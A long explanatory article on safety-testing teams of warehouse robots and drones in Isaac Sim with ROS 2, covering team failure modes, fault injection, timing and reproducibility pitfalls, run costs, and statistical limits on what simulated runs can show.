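# Safety testing of robot teams in simulation with Isaac Sim and ROS 2: benefits, limits and transfer to physical hardware

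## Robot teams, simulators and what a safety test asks

Safety testing in simulation means running robots in a computer model of the place where they will work, deliberately creating problems for them, and recording whether anything dangerous happens. A robot team is two or more robots that share a space or a task, so one robot's behaviour affects another's safety. Engineers test such teams by combining Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, with ROS 2, the second version of the open-source Robot Operating System, which lets the programs of one or more robots exchange messages. They want to know what they can conclude about the physical robots from a collision in the model or the absence of one.

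Warehouse vehicles are the most familiar robot teams. Macenski, Foote and colleagues report in *Robot Operating System 2* (2022), a review of ROS 2 by several of its developers, that the Canadian company OTTO Motors runs more than 100 of its self-driving carriers in a single building. Drones that fly in formation or share airspace are also a team. The flight experiments in *Robust MADER* (2023) used up to six drones among moving obstacles, at speeds of up to 5.8 metres per second. Several legged robots patrolling one perimeter are a team too. Ghost Robotics of Philadelphia, also covered in the ROS 2 review, works with the US military on base security using its four-legged robots.

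### How a team fails when every robot works

Software testers distinguish a fault, such as a wrong or missing line of code, from a failure, which is the system's inability to do what it is required to do. Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues note in *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of 247 papers on robot testing, that robot failures often arise from interactions between components. In a team, the components include the other robots, and the team may fail even if no individual robot has a fault.

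The plainest case is deadlock, in which each robot waits for something that another robot holds and none can go on. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a thesis on transport robots in warehouses and factories, gives an example with three vehicles on five sections of track. When the third vehicle makes an ordinary move from section 5 into section 3, the vehicles permanently block one another. In 1971, Edward Coffman and colleagues set out the four conditions that a deadlock requires: each party has exclusive use of what it holds, keeps it while waiting for more, and cannot be forced to give it up, and the waiting forms a closed circle. Vehicles in a narrow aisle meet the first three conditions if they cannot back out, because two vehicles cannot occupy the same spot and a waiting vehicle still occupies its own. The traffic software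 can then prevent deadlock only by keeping the waiting from forming a circle.

Livelock is similar to deadlock, except that the robots keep moving without making progress. For example, two robots might reach for the same shelf, both back off, and both try again, repeating this endlessly. Neither deadlock nor livelock hurts anybody by itself, but either becomes a safety problem when it blocks an escape route or when somebody walks in among the vehicles to clear it.

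Stale information causes collisions more directly. Suppose each drone in a group plans its own path and broadcasts it to the rest. If the broadcasts arrive late, two drones planning at nearly the same time can choose paths that cross, because neither has the other's new path. An earlier paper on the same planner, *Robust MADER* (2022), describes this problem and adds a waiting period in which each drone checks for late messages before it commits to a path. In flights with MADER, the planner without that check, a separate safety monitor caught seven potential collisions.

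A local problem can also spread through the messages a team uses to coordinate. European standards require an emergency stop on every driverless industrial truck. Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen (2026) write in *No Need to Stop the Fleet* that in practice one broken robot or fallen object can halt an entire fleet, and that fleets now run to hundreds of vehicles. They propose closing off only the affected area, and they prove that robots on a grid can be sent around it without colliding if they keep a minimum separation. They treat planning time and message delay as negligible in the proof, and note that on a physical floor the distance at which a robot may still turn away would need adjusting for both. A halt is at least safe, but a robot that broadcasts a wrong position can cause its neighbours to drive into it.

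The last of these failures comes from running copies of the same software on every robot. *ROS* (Quigley, Gerkey and colleagues, 2009), the paper that introduced the first version of the Robot Operating System, shows how to run a multi-robot experiment by starting a separately named copy of the same navigation software for each robot, without changing the code. This saves a great deal of work, but it also puts any error in that software into every robot. If the code misreads a glass wall, all the robots misread it, and none can check another.

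### What the simulator computes and what the middleware carries

A physics simulator starts from a description of a scene, which gives the shape, mass, position and speed of every body, the joints between them, and properties such as friction. It then moves time forward in small steps. At each step it adds up the forces from gravity, motors and contact, works out how each body accelerates, and updates positions and speeds. It then computes what each sensor would register in the new state, such as the distances from a laser scanner or the image from a camera. The robot's software reads these values and issues a command, and the next step begins.

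Every part of a simulation is an approximation. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists what simulators commonly leave out or simplify. Most treat robots as perfectly rigid, few model the battery, and simulated people are usually simple agents with predefined movements. Fidelity is how closely a simulated quantity matches the physical one. The same simulator can have high fidelity for wheel speed and low fidelity for a slipping tyre.

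Middleware is software that carries messages between programs. Quigley and colleagues described ROS as a "structured communications layer" above the ordinary operating system. Its programs, called nodes, publish messages under a named topic, and any other node can subscribe to that topic. A laser driver might publish scans, and a localisation node might subscribe to them to estimate the robot's position. Publishers and subscribers generally have no information about each other.

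That last property is the reason for joining the two tools. A simulator can publish artificial scans on the topic that the real laser would use, and the navigation software runs as it would on the robot. NVIDIA's *A Beginner’s Guide to Simulating and Testing Robots with ROS 2* describes this as a way to test a whole fleet with each robot running its own perception software. The connection is close to essential for testing a team, because late messages, spreading faults and copied errors arise in the software and the traffic between programs, which a simulation of the robots' motion alone would not include.

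### From Gazebo to graphics processors

Multi-robot simulators have existed for more than twenty years. In *Design and use paradigms for Gazebo, an open-source multi-robot simulator*, Koenig and Howard (2004) observed that most simulators of the time worked only in two dimensions, and offered a three-dimensional one with physics. According to the Player/Stage project's page on *Gazebo*, the project's older two-dimensional tool, Stage, simulated a very large population of robots at low fidelity, while Gazebo simulated a small population at high fidelity. Users could usually run the same control programs on either. Simulators still have to trade off the number of robots against the detail of each.

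Stanford University and the company Willow Garage followed with ROS in 2009, reusing the Player project's drivers, navigation software and simulators. ROS suited research better than fleets. Programs found each other through one central name server, and the system could go down if that server failed. Message delivery also suffered on poor wireless links. According to Macenski and colleagues, OTTO Motors could not test more than 25 robots on one ROS 1 network. ROS 2 replaced the custom message transport with an industrial standard, the Data Distribution Service, and let programs discover each other directly. With that change, in 2017, OTTO moved to fleets of 100 or more robots.

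Simulation moved to graphics processors for a different purpose, which was to train robots in many environments at once. Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues (2021), in *Isaac Gym*, simulated tens of thousands of environments simultaneously by keeping both the physics and the learning on one graphics chip. These environments do not interact, so robots in separate environments cannot block, mislead or hit one another and are not a team. *Isaac Lab* (2025), the successor to Isaac Gym, runs on top of Isaac Sim, which combines NVIDIA's physics engine with detailed rendering of camera images. Gao, Pagnucco and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Isaac Sim*, compare the features of nine simulators and call Isaac Sim the most comprehensive. One of the four authors works at NVIDIA, and the comparison does not measure how accurately any of the simulators reproduces a physical robot.

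### Training, measuring and looking for harm

People use the same simulator, often with the same robots and warehouse, for training, measuring performance and safety testing. In training, a learning algorithm improves a robot's policy, the rule that turns sensor readings into actions, over many simulated attempts. To measure performance, engineers stop changing the policy, run it on typical tasks and report an average, such as the share of deliveries completed. In safety testing, they also leave the software unchanged, but they look for the conditions under which the robots do harm. Completing 99 percent of deliveries may be a very good score for a fleet, but a safety tester still wants to know what happened in the remaining one percent and what would happen in situations that the delivery schedule never produced.

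Each safety test therefore needs a scenario that fully specifies the place, the robots, their tasks, the people and the disturbances. An adversarial condition is a disturbance chosen because it is likely to cause harm, whether an attacker, a fault or bad luck would produce it. Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure during the run, for instance by silencing a sensor or delaying a message. A safety violation is an event that the test counts as unsafe, such as a collision or entry into a forbidden zone. The test oracle is the rule or program that decides whether a run passed. Chur and colleagues give the example of a restaurant robot that must not crash into people or exceed 0.8 metres per second. Both requirements can serve as oracles for one robot, but a team needs further rules, such as limits on the distance between robots and on how long a group may stand still.

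### What people claim for simulation

Testing robot teams in a simulator has four claimed benefits: nobody gets hurt, and engineers can make many runs, repeat a run exactly and produce rare events on demand. The drone company Auterion told Macenski and colleagues that it flew about 22,000 simulated hours in 2021, including situations too risky to try with hardware, and estimated that this saved the work of 12 full-time engineers. These figures are the company's own estimates, and they do not show how many of the faults found in simulation would have appeared in flight.

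Nobody gets hurt in a simulated run, but the risk returns when someone relies on the result to let robots onto a floor with people. How many runs are practical depends on what each run simulates, so the figures from Isaac Gym do not apply to a simulated warehouse where fifty robots share one world and each runs its own navigation software.

A simulated test is harder to repeat exactly when it involves middleware such as ROS 2. ROS 2 programs exchange messages without waiting for each other, and its developers concede that this can make deterministic execution more difficult. Two runs from the same starting point may then deliver messages in a different order, which matters if message order causes the collision. Gao and colleagues point out that a simulator can generate rare events, such as accidents and near misses, by program. Their examples mostly concern training images, such as images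 of indoor fires, and somebody has to think of an event before a program can produce it.

### Missed failures and false alarms

A paired test checks a simulated verdict by running the same scenario in simulation and on hardware. Any difference between the two outcomes is part of the sim-to-real gap. If the safety test has a pass-or-fail oracle, the pair of runs has four possible results.

| | Violation on hardware | No violation on hardware |
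|---|---|---|
| **Violation in simulation** | Failure correctly predicted | False alarm (false positive) |
| **No violation in simulation** | Missed failure (false negative) | Pass correctly predicted |

A false alarm wastes engineering time, and enough of them will lead a company to ignore its simulator. A missed failure is worse, because the company then deploys robots that still have the hazard. Two ratios summarise the table. Precision is the share of simulated failures that also occur on hardware, and recall is the share of hardware failures that the simulation predicted. Engineers who rerun only the simulated failures on real robots can calculate precision but not recall, because the missed failures are among the scenarios that passed in simulation.

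### Why good transfer of a policy is weak evidence

Policies trained in simulation now control real walking robots, robot hands and racing drones. It is tempting to conclude that the simulators are accurate enough for safety tests too. Aljalbout and colleagues give the terms for seeing why that does not follow. They separate the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and the real environment, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well one policy does in each:

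performance gap = |J(simulation) − J(real world)|

Here J is the policy's expected score, an average over many runs. The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large, if the policy is robust to the difference. Developers vary friction, mass, lighting and delays during training to achieve this robustness.

A safety test has no such tolerance. A vehicle braking from 2 metres per second at the limit of its tyres' grip stops in a distance of v²/(2μg), where v is speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration of gravity. With a simulated μ of 0.6, it stops in 0.34 metres. If the real floor has a μ of 0.3, it needs 0.68 metres. A policy that habitually keeps a metre of clearance does well both in simulation and on the real floor, so it appears to transfer very well. But if another robot stops suddenly half a metre ahead, the vehicle passes the test in simulation and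 collides on the real floor.

A simulation can also match the success rate on hardware without predicting any of the physical failures. Suppose a team attempts the same 1,000 deliveries in simulation and on hardware and completes 990 each time, so the gap in success rate is zero. If the ten simulated failures are collisions at the loading dock and the ten physical ones are collisions at a blind corner, then every simulated failure was a false alarm and the simulation missed every physical failure, so its precision and recall are both zero.

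Training and safety testing also tend to call for opposite robot behaviour. In their survey, Aljalbout and colleagues note that running slowly and avoiding aggressive manoeuvres is a practical way to improve transfer, because it makes the robot less sensitive to errors in the model. Safety tests deliberately include hard braking, failed sensors and physical contact, and contact is a key source of the reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues also warn that policies can score well by exploiting a simulator's inaccuracies. An automated search for collisions can exploit them too, and return a crash that is possible only under the simulator's physics.

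## How Isaac Sim and ROS 2 run a test of several robots

Two driverless vehicles, A and B, approach a warehouse crossing at right angles, each at 1.5 metres per second. Each is a metre long and a metre wide, so their paths share one square metre of floor. B has right of way and holds its speed. A has to decide whether to cross ahead of B, and it gets B's position only from the messages B broadcasts.

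A decides whether to cross when its front is one metre from the shared square. To clear the square, it must travel three metres: one to reach it, one to cross it and one to bring its tail out. This takes 2 seconds, in which time B travels 3 metres. The engineers have added half a metre of margin, so A goes if B is at least 3.5 metres from the square and brakes if B is closer. Suppose the network delivers B's positions half a second late. B travels 0.75 metres in that time, so when A receives a distance of 3.5 metres, B is actually 2.75 metres away. B reaches the square 1.83 seconds later, while the last 25 centimetres of A are still inside, and the vehicles collide even though each followed its rule.

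Software-in-the-loop testing connects the real robot software to simulated sensors and motors, so engineers can look for this collision without physical vehicles. NVIDIA's *Software-in-the-Loop (SIL)* describes this set-up for a forklift safety system, with a virtual warehouse, forklift and cameras.

### From the scene file to a sensor reading

A test starts with a scene file in OpenUSD (Universal Scene Description), the format Isaac Sim uses. The file describes the warehouse, the vehicles and their sensors, along with physical properties such as mass and friction. Much of this comes ready-made; Gao and colleagues count up to 50 robot models, more than 20 types of sensor and a set of human characters that includes a worker. For the crossing, the file needs two copies of the same vehicle, each in its own aisle a few metres from the crossing.

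When the run starts, the physics engine reads the file and builds its own version of every object. After each time step, it writes back the new state for other parts of the simulator to use, as NVIDIA's *Physics* explains. The renderer, which produces the images, gets the new positions through a fast data store on the graphics processor, according to NVIDIA's *Physics Data Flow and Engine Integration*. Test code can read positions, speeds and contacts directly from the engine.

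At the default of 60 physics steps per second, each step covers 16.7 milliseconds, so a vehicle travelling at 1.5 metres per second moves 2.5 centimetres per step. Rendering can run at a different rate. NVIDIA's *Physics Simulation Fundamentals* gives the example of 100 physics steps and 30 images per second. Most images then follow three steps but some follow four, so the simulated time between images is slightly uneven.

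Each sensor can have its own rate too. In the example in NVIDIA's *ROS2 Setting Publish Rates*, a laser scanner (lidar) delivers 5 scans a second and a camera delivers 15 images. B would move 30 centimetres between two scans, so if the simulated rate differs from the real sensor's, A receives data about B more or less often than it would on the hardware. The lidar also has two rate settings that must match. If they differ, it sends a partial scan every frame instead of one full scan, and a robot may hit something because of a fault that the hardware does not have. Even at the right rates, the readings can be no more accurate than the sensor model.

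### How messages reach the right robot

The ROS 2 bridge in Isaac Sim turns simulated readings into ROS 2 messages and incoming commands into motion. Users set it up as a diagram of small blocks, called an action graph. One block might read the lidar and the next publish the scan, while another determines when the others run. NVIDIA's *ROS 2 Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes a trigger that fires once per rendered image from one that fires once per physics step. With the image trigger, a slow graphics processor also slows down messages unrelated to images, such as wheel speeds.

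At the crossing, the bridge publishes A's scan, and A's localisation program uses it to estimate A's position. B's software estimates B's position in the same way and broadcasts it. A's planner compares the two positions and publishes a speed command to go or brake. The bridge passes that command to A's simulated wheels, and the next physics step moves A accordingly.

A and B run copies of the same programs, which would publish on topics with the same names, so A could steer by B's scanner. Each robot therefore gets a namespace, a prefix added to all its topic names. NVIDIA's *Multiple Robot ROS2 Navigation* uses the namespaces carter1, carter2 and carter3 for three wheeled Nova Carter robots in a simulated hospital, each with its own copy of Nav2, the standard ROS 2 navigation software. *Set Up Additional ROS Features*, part of an NVIDIA training course, shows how to store the prefix in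 the scene file as a property of the robot. Automatic prefixing does not work for every block in complicated scenes, so testers need to check the topic names before they trust a result.

The programs must also use the same clock. Isaac Sim can publish its simulated time on a topic named /clock. NVIDIA's *ROS 2 Clock* explains that a ROS 2 program follows that clock when its use_sim_time setting is true. If A's planner stays on the computer's clock, it will compare the timestamp on B's position with the wrong current time and miscalculate how old the position is.

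### The log and the verdict

The test oracle should use the vehicles' true positions, because A's and B's estimates of their own positions may both be wrong. NVIDIA's *ROS2 Simulation Control* documents a request that returns the true position and velocity of every object whose name matches a pattern. For the crossing, the log should record these true positions alongside the positions that A received from B. Testers can then see from the log that the vehicles collided and that the 0.75-metre gap between the true and received positions was the cause.

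Two details of these data can produce a wrong verdict. The acceleration field always reads zero, so an oracle that checks for harsh braking must calculate deceleration from successive speeds. Isaac Sim can also return the box that encloses an object, but the sides of the box always align with the axes of the warehouse. A vehicle one metre square that has turned 45 degrees gets a box 1.41 metres on a side, so an oracle that tests whether boxes overlap will report collisions between vehicles that never touched.

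Contact reports from the PhysX physics engine avoid that error, but they omit some objects, including particles and deformable bodies, according to NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations*. If a tester models a strip curtain or a sack of grain as a deformable body, a vehicle can drive into it without the oracle detecting the collision.

### How a script runs a thousand scenarios

An engineer can load a scene and press Play, but searching for rare collisions requires many runs with small changes between them. *simulation_interfaces* (Dabrowski, 2026) documents a standard set of ROS 2 requests for controlling any simulator that supports them. Version 1.0.0 appeared in April 2025. The standard's contributors, who include engineers from Robotec.ai, Open Robotics and NVIDIA, added a way to load whole worlds in July 2025 and to create several objects with one request in April 2026.

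Isaac Sim's implementation offers 19 services, which are single requests with a reply, and one action, a longer request that reports progress and that the script can cancel. A script for the crossing would go through these steps:

1. Load the warehouse file. Isaac Sim refuses if a simulation is playing.
2. Spawn vehicles A and B at the starting positions for this scenario.
3. Start both sets of navigation software and send each vehicle its destination.
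4. Let the simulation play, or pause it and advance it by a chosen number of steps at a time.
5. Read and log the true positions, and apply the oracle.
6. Reset, which deletes everything the script spawned, and begin again with new values.

Eleven message delays from 0 to 1 second, five speeds and twenty starting offsets give 1,100 scenarios, which the script can run unattended. NVIDIA taught this kind of automation in a course first given at the ROSCon conference in 2025, *Scalable Multi-Robot Scene Workflows Using ROS Simulation Interfaces Standard in Isaac Sim*. In the exercise, a script sends a Carter robot to a table and, if necessary, spawns a second robot there to push a cube. The course does not include a safety test, but a safety test would use the same requests.

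Gazebo implements the same interfaces, so much of a control script can carry over between the two simulators. Scenes carry over less easily, because Isaac Sim loads only OpenUSD files through these interfaces.

When scenarios run back to back, data from one run can carry over into the next. Isaac Lab's *Known Issues* notes that lidar scans, camera images and contact readings keep their old values after a reset until the simulation moves forward. A's first scan in a new run could therefore show B in the middle of the crossing, where it ended the previous run, and A would brake for a vehicle that is no longer there. The first few camera images may also be blank, and the suggested workaround is to render about a dozen frames before starting.

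The reset request affects only the simulator. Navigation programs outside it keep their maps and position estimates until the script clears that data or restarts the programs. By default, simulated time keeps counting upward when the simulation stops and restarts, because many programs misbehave when time jumps backwards, so the script must measure time in each scenario from that scenario's start.

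### Release 6.2 and its two physics engines

The newest version of Isaac Sim in NVIDIA's *Release notes* in late November 2026 was 6.2.0. NVIDIA's PhysX remains the default physics engine. Users can choose Newton 1.6.1 instead, though Newton was still experimental in Isaac Sim 6.0, according to that version's documentation. Only one engine can be active, and users must choose it before the simulation starts. PhysX can handle soft bodies and follow changes to the scene file during a run, while Newton's data interface covers rigid bodies, jointed mechanisms and contacts between rigid bodies.

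Testers can easily check a suspicious crash by rerunning it in a different physics engine. If robots A and B collide under PhysX but miss each other under Newton, the collision may depend on how one engine computes contact. Agreement between the engines is much weaker evidence of what would happen on the real floor, because both read the same friction values from the same scene file.

Release 6.2 also corrected errors that could have affected earlier tests. With Newton, runs that divided each step into an even number of substeps could lose one of them, and some contact points were converted incorrectly into warehouse coordinates. Testers therefore need to store the version number with every verdict and rerun important scenarios after an upgrade. An upgrade can also change object names. Those generated automatically in the simulation interfaces now give the full path within the scene. A script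 that searches for an old name might find no vehicles and hence no collisions, so it should confirm that it has received data for both A and B before it records a pass.

### Where to inject a fault

Testers can introduce a fault at four places between the warehouse floor and the robot's decisions.

| Place | What the tester changes | Example at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Objects, people, floor friction | A pallet lies across A's exit from the square |
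| Sensor data | Scans or images on their way to the robot's software | A's scanner goes dead two metres before the square |
| Messages | Delay, loss, order or content of traffic between robots | B's positions reach A half a second late |
| Robot software | A running program, its settings or its code | A's localisation program crashes |

Scene faults need no extra tools, because the simulation interfaces can create, move and delete objects during a run. However, a script can also create impossible situations. If it places a person 30 centimetres in front of a vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second, the vehicle will hit the person whatever its software does, so the failure provides no useful information about the software. The script has to make the person move into the vehicle's path from elsewhere in the scene, at a human speed.

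Simulating a slippery floor requires similar care. PhysX accepts a new friction value during a run, but Isaac Lab's developers strongly advise against changing surface materials on the graphics processor once a run has begun, because this can disrupt the physics and make the run less repeatable. A safer method is to build a slippery patch into the scene from the start and let robot A drive onto it.

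Testers can simulate sensor and message faults by putting a small relay program between publisher and subscriber. In the crossing test, they rename the topic on which vehicle B broadcasts its position. The relay receives each position, holds it for half a second and publishes it under the topic name that vehicle A expects, so neither vehicle's software has to change. The relay can also drop messages, deliver them out of order or replace them with false positions, as an attacker might. A constant delay is a crude imitation of a busy wireless network, where delays vary and several messages may be lost together.

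Faults in the robot software are the most direct to inject, because the test runs the real software. A tester can stop a program, start it with a wrong setting or put back an old bug to see whether the oracle catches it. To reproduce a software error shared by the whole fleet, the tester has to put the same fault into A and B together. It also helps to trigger a fault by simulated position, for example when A is two metres from the square, because a fault timed by the computer's clock will occur at a different point in the aisle if the simulation speed changes.

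### When the simulator and the software run at different speeds

Simulated time can run more slowly than real time. The real-time factor is the simulated time that has passed divided by the real time that has passed, so at a factor of 0.25 the simulator needs four seconds to compute one second in the warehouse. The navigation software runs on an ordinary processor and takes as long to calculate as it ever does. This gives a simple rule:

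apparent delay = real-time factor × computing time on the test computer

Suppose A's planner needs 100 milliseconds to react to an obstacle. On the real floor, A travels 15 centimetres in that time. In a simulation running at a quarter of real-time speed, the same calculation takes 25 milliseconds of simulated time, and A travels less than 4 centimetres. If A brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs another 56 centimetres to stop, so it stops within 60 centimetres in simulation but needs 71 on the real floor. With an obstacle 65 centimetres ahead, A passes the simulated test but hits the obstacle on the real floor.

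Setting use_sim_time on every program makes the timestamps consistent, but the planner still does 100 milliseconds of work while only 25 milliseconds pass in the simulated warehouse.

The same mismatch can make an injected fault too small to have its intended effect. If the simulation runs at quarter speed and the relay at the crossing holds B's positions for half a second by the computer's clock, only 0.125 seconds pass in the warehouse, and the positions are 19 centimetres out instead of 75. When A reads 3.5 metres, B is really 3.31 metres away and arrives after 2.2 seconds. A has left the square by then, so the test records a pass. To prevent this, the relay has to count the half second on the simulated clock.

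A slow simulation can also make robots look worse than they are. MyBotShop's *Isaac Simulation*, a robot vendor's account of its own trials, describes one Nova Carter with lidars and cameras in a small simulated warehouse. When a person walked through, the robot's obstacle map showed them only after they had moved on, leaving outdated marks. MyBotShop blames the simulation, thinks the delay is less likely on a real robot, and suggests Gazebo for testing safety protocols. It gives no timings, so the cause could be either late sensor data or navigation software short of processor time.

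NVIDIA's *ROS 2 Troubleshooting* describes the same kind of problem with several robots. If robots collide in the multi-robot navigation example, the likely reason is that Nav2 cannot keep up with the sensor data on an overloaded processor and misses commands. A tester who did not know this would report collisions caused by the test computer as robot failures.

The test is too lenient if the simulator has slowed down more than the software, because the apparent delay is then too short, and too harsh if the software has slowed down more. Suppose several robots' software shares one processor and the 100-millisecond calculation stretches to 800. At a real-time factor of 0.25, the calculation takes 200 milliseconds of simulated time instead of 100, and A travels 30 centimetres before reacting.

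Engineers can keep the test computer's speed from affecting the results by advancing the simulation in controlled steps. The script pauses the simulator, waits for the planner's command, and applies it only after simulated time has advanced by as much as the robot's own computer would have needed. This requires measuring how long the computation takes on the robot and how much that time varies. NVIDIA notes that a request for a single step uses two steps internally, which matters for timing at the millisecond level.

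The log should at least record the real-time factor throughout each run. The usual ROS 2 command for checking message rates is a poor substitute because it counts messages per second of real time. If the simulation runs at half speed, messages sent at 120 per simulated second appear to arrive at 60 per second, even though the settings are correct.

### When the same test gives a different result

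Engineers can diagnose a collision much more easily, and confirm a repair more easily, if they can replay the collision exactly. Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism* states that simulations of rigid bodies and jointed mechanisms give identical results when the hardware, the version of Isaac Sim and the random seed are the same. The seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices. This guarantee covers two wheeled vehicles on a hard floor.

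A different graphics card may round numbers differently, and small differences can grow over many steps. A colleague who reruns the crossing on another machine may therefore see A clear the square. PhysX does not guarantee repeatable results at all for cloth or soft bodies. Changing physical parameters during a run can also change the results by altering the order of calculations on the graphics card.

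Saving the simulation just before a crash and replaying only the last seconds is also unreliable. The scene file cannot store the internal data PhysX keeps about objects that are touching, so a run resumed during contact may turn out differently. NVIDIA recommends restarting from the beginning. This is a serious restriction for vehicles, since their wheels are touching the floor whenever a tester might want to save.

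Even with perfectly repeatable physics and the same seed, the timing of ROS 2 messages varies between runs, because the operating system controls when each program runs. Suppose B broadcasts its position every 100 milliseconds and moves 15 centimetres between broadcasts. If A decides just before a new message arrives, it may read 3.55 metres and go. If the message arrives first, A reads 3.40 metres and brakes. A delay of a few milliseconds can therefore reverse the decision and possibly the test's verdict.

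The test script can also add variation. According to NVIDIA's *[isaacsim.ros2.sim_control] ROS 2 Simulation Control*, Isaac Sim handles control requests on several threads at once, so two requests that the script sends close together, such as one to move a pallet and another to read A's position, may take effect in either order. The script can avoid this by waiting for each reply before it sends the next request.

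Advancing the simulation one step at a time and waiting for every robot to respond removes much of the remaining variation, but it also removes chance variations in timing that the real fleet will have. Engineers may want to use controlled steps to diagnose a known collision and repeated free-running tests to measure how often it occurs. Because a single free-running test is only one sample, the useful result is the share of repetitions that failed.

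### What the runs cost

Published figures for the speed of several ROS 2 robots in Isaac Sim are scarce, and the most detailed ones come from users asking for help. One user of NVIDIA's developer forum, in *How can we get simulation time close to real time?*, measured the real-time factor on a rented cloud computer with an NVIDIA A10G graphics card:

| Scene | Real-time factor |
|---|---|
| No robot | 0.90 |
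| Nova Carter with its sensors, without ROS 2 | 0.88 |
| One Nova Carter with ROS 2 | 0.19 |
| Three Nova Carters with ROS 2 | 0.14 |

The user had already switched off nearly every sensor output except one camera and the 3D lidar on each robot. Before that, the factor was about 0.08. It rose to about 0.5 with no camera or lidar rendering, but the navigation software could not work without those sensors. The first robot with ROS 2 caused most of the slowdown, and the next two added comparatively little. These are one person's measurements on one set-up, and the user hoped to improve the factor with different settings.

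A faster graphics card may not help much. The same user tried a machine with several more powerful cards and saw little change. In *Low RTF (~0.24) in Isaac Sim 5.1 on RTX 5090*, another forum user ran the navigation example with one Nova Carter on a high-end laptop and got a real-time factor of 0.24 while the graphics processor was only about a third busy. Something else was slowing the simulation, but the thread ended without identifying it. NVIDIA's support staff replied that they do not usually recommend laptops for Isaac Sim.

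Simulations without cameras can also run slower than real time. A third user, in *Improving RTF with high physics time steps*, simulated ROS 2 transport vehicles on a track with no cameras. The simulation ran at 0.3 to 0.4 of real speed, and at 0.5 to 0.6 after tuning. Controlling the simulation step by step from a script also slows it down. According to an answer in *Real-Time Factor Significantly Slower When Running Isaac Sim as Standalone Python Script*, throughput is then roughly half that of the desktop application, because physics and rendering no longer overlap.

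At a real-time factor of 0.14, a crossing scenario that lasts 30 simulated seconds takes about three and a half minutes to run. All 1,100 scenarios take about 65 hours on one machine, without repetitions. The runs are independent, so several machines can share them, but a single scenario with a large fleet still has to run as one simulated world.

Simpler simulators can require less computation per run. Gao and colleagues' comparison lists Gazebo as strong in sensors and ROS support but without ray tracing or native support for soft bodies, cloth and fluids. Those omissions may matter little when rigid vehicles with laser scanners cross paths, but they matter more if vehicle A has to recognise vehicle B in a camera image under warehouse lighting.

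Two-dimensional simulators can handle more robots. In *IR-SIM*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed one step for 1,000 robots, each with a 64-beam lidar, in 178 milliseconds on a single processor core. Without sensors, the step took 59 milliseconds. These figures cannot be compared directly with those of the forum users, because the paper compared IR-SIM with other lightweight simulators, not Isaac Sim, and the robots replayed recorded movements instead of each running a full navigation stack.

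The collision between A and B depends mainly on speed, distance and the age of a message, all of which a 2D model can represent. Testers could try thousands of delays and starting positions in a light 2D simulator, then rerun the collisions and near misses in Isaac Sim with the full robot software. IR-SIM includes a bridge to Isaac Sim for such reruns. The light simulator will miss any hazard it cannot represent, such as a wheel that slips or a pallet that hides B from A's camera, so testers should also use Isaac Sim to rerun some scenarios that had no collision or near miss in the light simulator.

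## What theory says simulated runs can establish

Suppose the engineers run the warehouse crossing 3,000 times in Isaac Sim, picking speeds, starting positions and message delays at random each time, and vehicles A and B never collide. That does not show that a collision is impossible. If each run has a probability p of ending in a collision, n clean runs in a row have a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this comes to just under 0.05. A collision rate of 0.001 or more would therefore produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty, so the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate in the simulator is below 0.001. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a rule for any large n:

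upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly.

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) proves a general version that also covers records with failures. One collision in 3,000 runs raises the limit to about 0.0016, and two raise it to about 0.0021. At a given confidence level, the limit depends only on the numbers of runs and failures, so it is the same for fifty vehicles as for two. However, each run with fifty vehicles takes much longer to compute.

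A rate of 0.001 is still high for a busy floor, because it allows two collisions a day if vehicles meet at crossings 2,000 times a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take 3 million runs without a collision. One forum user measured a real-time factor of 0.14 with three robots. At that speed, 3,000 runs of 30 simulated seconds take about 180 hours on one machine, and 3 million would take about 20 years.

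### Independent runs from real conditions

The proof assumes that the runs are independent and that the simulator reproduces both the robots' behaviour and the mix of conditions they will meet. Vincent and colleagues concede that neither assumption ever holds exactly. They checked their limits in MuJoCo, another physics simulator, not on physical robots.

If old lidar scans remain after a reset, one run affects the next and the runs are not independent. Too little variety can be as serious a problem. If the 3,000 runs consist of 30 warehouse layouts with 100 runs each, and the layout determines whether A and B collide, the engineers have effectively tested only 30 cases. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 0.1 instead of 0.001. The 1,100 crossing scenarios in the previous section are not random samples either, because the script steps through evenly spaced delays, speeds and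 offsets. If all of them pass, the engineers know that those 1,100 combinations are safe in the simulator, but they can't infer a failure rate from them.

Choosing among software versions also weakens the result. Suppose the engineers test 20 versions, compute a 95% limit for each and release the one with the lowest limit. They may have picked the version with the luckiest runs. In the worst case, the confidence in the chosen limit falls to 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Vincent and colleagues correct for this by using a higher confidence level for each version. With 20 versions, each limit needs 99.7% confidence, and the limit after n runs without a failure becomes roughly 6/n.

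Even when the physics is perfect, the results depend on how often each condition occurs in the test runs. Suppose A and B collide in one out of five crossings when a message arrives more than half a second late, and never otherwise. If the test script produces such delays once in 10,000 runs, 3,000 runs will most likely produce no collisions. If the warehouse network produces them once in 50 crossings, the real collision rate is 0.004, four times the limit the engineers calculated. The engineers need records from the real network before they can choose the delays for the test script.

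### Why paired tests set the limit

Every scenario that fails on hardware either fails in simulation as well or is a missed failure. The scenarios that fail in both cannot outnumber those that fail in simulation, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + probability of a missed failure

The last term is a share of all scenarios, and engineers can estimate it only from paired tests. Suppose they have 3,000 clean simulated runs and 60 paired tests, drawn at random from the same conditions, in which nothing failed in simulation or on hardware. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3/3,000, or 0.001, for the simulated failure rate and 3/60, or 0.05, for the probability of a missed failure. The real failure rate is then below about 0.051.

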